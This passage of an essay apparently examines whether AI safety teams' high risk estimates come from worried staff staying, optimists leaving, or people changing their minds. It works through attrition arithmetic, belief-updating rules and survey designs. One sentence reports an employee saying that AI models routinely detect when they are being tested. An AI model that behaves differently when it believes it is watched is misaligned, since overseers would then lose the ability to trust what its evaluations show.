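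Far more worried people stay than resign in public. Nolan mentions a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. If 20 of them had since resigned with a public warning, that would be enough for months of headlines, but it would be only about 1.5% of the signatories. It also would not show whether optimists were leaving at a rate of 1% or 15%.

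Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, Anthropic is probably not steadily losing its most worried people, because its longest-serving staff would then tend to be calmer than newer staff. The pattern he describes could arise because optimists leave early or grow more worried, or because the founders and first recruits were very worried from the start and now hold the senior jobs.

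### What different exit rates would do

Suppose a safety team has 100 people. Twenty put the risk under 5%, 60 are in the middle, and 20 put it over 50%. Each year the team loses 10% of the optimists, 10% of the middle group and 25% of the pessimists, and it hires nobody. After three years it has:

optimists: 20 × 0.90³ = 14.6

middle group: 60 × 0.90³ = 43.7

pessimists: 20 × 0.75³ = 8.4

The team now has about 67 people, and the pessimists' share has fallen from 20% to 13%. The team would look more optimistic in a survey, although nobody has become more optimistic and more than a quarter of the optimists have left. If the optimists left at 25% a year and the pessimists at 10%, the pessimists' share would rise without anyone becoming more pessimistic.

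| History over three years | Under 5% | Middle | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting team | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Pessimists leave faster, no hiring | 22% | 66% | 13% |
| Optimists leave faster, no hiring | 13% | 66% | 22% |
| Pessimists leave faster, two recruits for each leaver | 21% | 63% | 15% |

Real AI companies also hire, and according to Fortune, DeepMind recently hired about two researchers or advanced engineers for each one who left. The ratio in 2025 was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. The last row of the table uses DeepMind's ratio and assumes that new hires have the same mix of views as the original team, which softens the effect a little. With Anthropic's ratio, the pessimists' share would still be about 19% after three years. But the team would have grown about fiftyfold, so actual exit rates at Anthropic must be far lower than in this example. In a company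 growing that fast, the views of new hires matter much more than who leaves.

The same approach gives a rough test of whether losing optimists could explain why safety researchers are so worried. Imagine a team that replaces everyone who leaves and stays the same size. In the long run, the number of people in each group settles at:

size of group = recruits per year / exit rate

If such a team recruited at random from AI researchers, people who put the risk below 25% would have to leave about 2.8 times as often as the rest for half the staff to put it at 25% or more, as at the 2026 summit. For example, if 28% of the less worried people left each year and 10% of the others did, the first group would stay 3.6 years on average and the second ten. Colleagues would probably notice a difference that large. The field has also grown quickly, so many staff joined too recently for exit rates to have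 had their full effect.

A smaller difference in exit rates is easier to believe. If self-selection had already made worried people twice as likely to enter the field, exit rates of about 14% for less worried people and 10% for worried people would account for the rest. Nobody would notice a gap of four percentage points without records.

Exit rates may also depend on temperament. Two people can both put the risk at 50%, but one may find it unbearable to think about every day. If that person burns out and leaves, the survey results hardly change, but the remaining staff are better at living with a high estimate.

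### Changing one's mind at work

Optimists who stay may gradually lose their optimism. A survey would record the same change whether their colleagues' arguments persuaded them or they just got tired of defending an unpopular view.

Staff at AI companies also see evidence that outsiders don't. Coxon told Axios that models detecting that they are being tested was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how a danger can feel more real when a person sees it up close. Over the years he has given less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical about doom than his reasoning was.

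Carlsmith also discusses a rule from probability theory that helps to distinguish evidence from social pressure. If someone's beliefs are consistent, their estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

estimate now = expected value of the later estimate

People can sometimes predict which way their own estimate will probably move. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can expect their estimate to fall slightly, as long as a small chance of a big rise balances the likely fall. But they can't give themselves more than a 20% chance of ending up at 25% or above, because 0.20 × 25% is already 5%.

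If a hundred people each start with a well-judged estimate of 5% and learn about separate matters, at most about 20 should end up at 25% or more. But safety researchers all watch the same technology, so one alarming year could give them all good reason to raise their estimates. If most of a team's optimists moved to 25%, a useful check would be to compare them with well-informed people elsewhere. If those people hadn't moved as far, the team either knew something they didn't or was influencing its own members.

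People also have motives to believe whatever makes staying comfortable. Turner lists shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company as pressures on anyone who stays to influence it from within. They can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the risk is low, or by accepting that it is high but believing that their own company is the safest one to be in the lead. Nolan reports that Coxon described Anthropic's staff in roughly the second way. Safety researchers also have a motive to keep their estimates high, because a high estimate makes their work more important. It isn't obvious which motive is stronger, and the answer may differ between a safety team and the rest of the company.

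### People who have published more than one estimate

Very few people have published estimates at several dates, and even fewer of them work for safety employers. According to *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, Carlsmith put the risk at 5% in a 2021 report and later raised it to over 10%, a change of at least 0.75 in log-odds.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports a larger change, from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, though there is no sign that its author works in AI safety. The author first multiplied the probabilities of 11 claims to get 37.5%. This seemed far too high, so the author cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and for anything the calculation had missed. A year later, some of the 11 probabilities had changed. The total rise was 1.8 units of log-odds, as wide as the middle half of answers at the 2026 summit, so one person's estimate can evidently change in a year by as much as many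 safety leaders' estimates differ from one another.

Estimates can fall too. In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023?*, one forum member reported a drop from about 30% to 25% because governments had taken GPT-4 more seriously than expected. Sevilla also moved towards scepticism, although he gave no earlier figure to compare with his 15%. These examples show that learning about AI does not make everyone more alarmed, but they are too few, and depend too much on who chooses to write about changing their mind, to show how often it does.

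Anyone studying belief change inside a team also has to allow for the shift among AI researchers generally. Their median risk estimate rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, a change of 0.75 in log-odds. If a safety team's median rose from 15% to 30% over the same period, its log-odds rose by 0.89. A rise of 0.75 would have taken the team to 27%, so at most a small part of the change needs a special explanation, such as an echo chamber. The comparison is rough because AI Impacts surveyed different people in the two rounds, and some of the rise in its median may come from who answered.

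### Telling departures from persuasion

Repeated anonymous surveys of a team can't show whether optimists left or changed their minds. In the example where optimists leave faster, their share of the team falls from 20% to 13%. It would fall just as far if optimists and their colleagues both left at 10% a year and 37% of the remaining optimists raised their estimates above 5%.

Following the same people would show which of these histories had happened. If the optimists had left, only about eight of the original 20 would still be on the team after three years, all with estimates still under 5%. If they had changed their minds, about 15 would still be there, but only nine would have estimates under 5%. An outside group could give each employee a code and ask the same question every year, both of the employees and of a panel of AI researchers who don't work on safety. The panel would show how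 much of any change was also happening outside safety research.

Confidential exit interviews would help explain why people leave. The interviewer should come from outside the company and talk to everyone who leaves, including those who quietly move to product jobs. Waiting a few months, until the person no longer needs a reference, would help. The interviewer would ask for the person's current risk estimate, how it had changed since they joined, where they were going next, and what would have made them stay. Asking only for the main reason wouldn't be enough. By Turner's account, the Pentagon deal decided when he left, but he had been considering leaving for months.

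A single team would rarely have enough people to detect a difference in exit rates between the two groups. If 10% of one group and 25% of the other left each year, about 73% of the first and 42% of the second would remain after three years. By the formula used earlier for fake job applications, a study would need about 37 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A team with 20 optimists would have to pool its records with at least one other team. Employers already know when people leave, so if applicants had given sealed risk estimates before they were hired, the outside group could match those estimates to the leaving dates.
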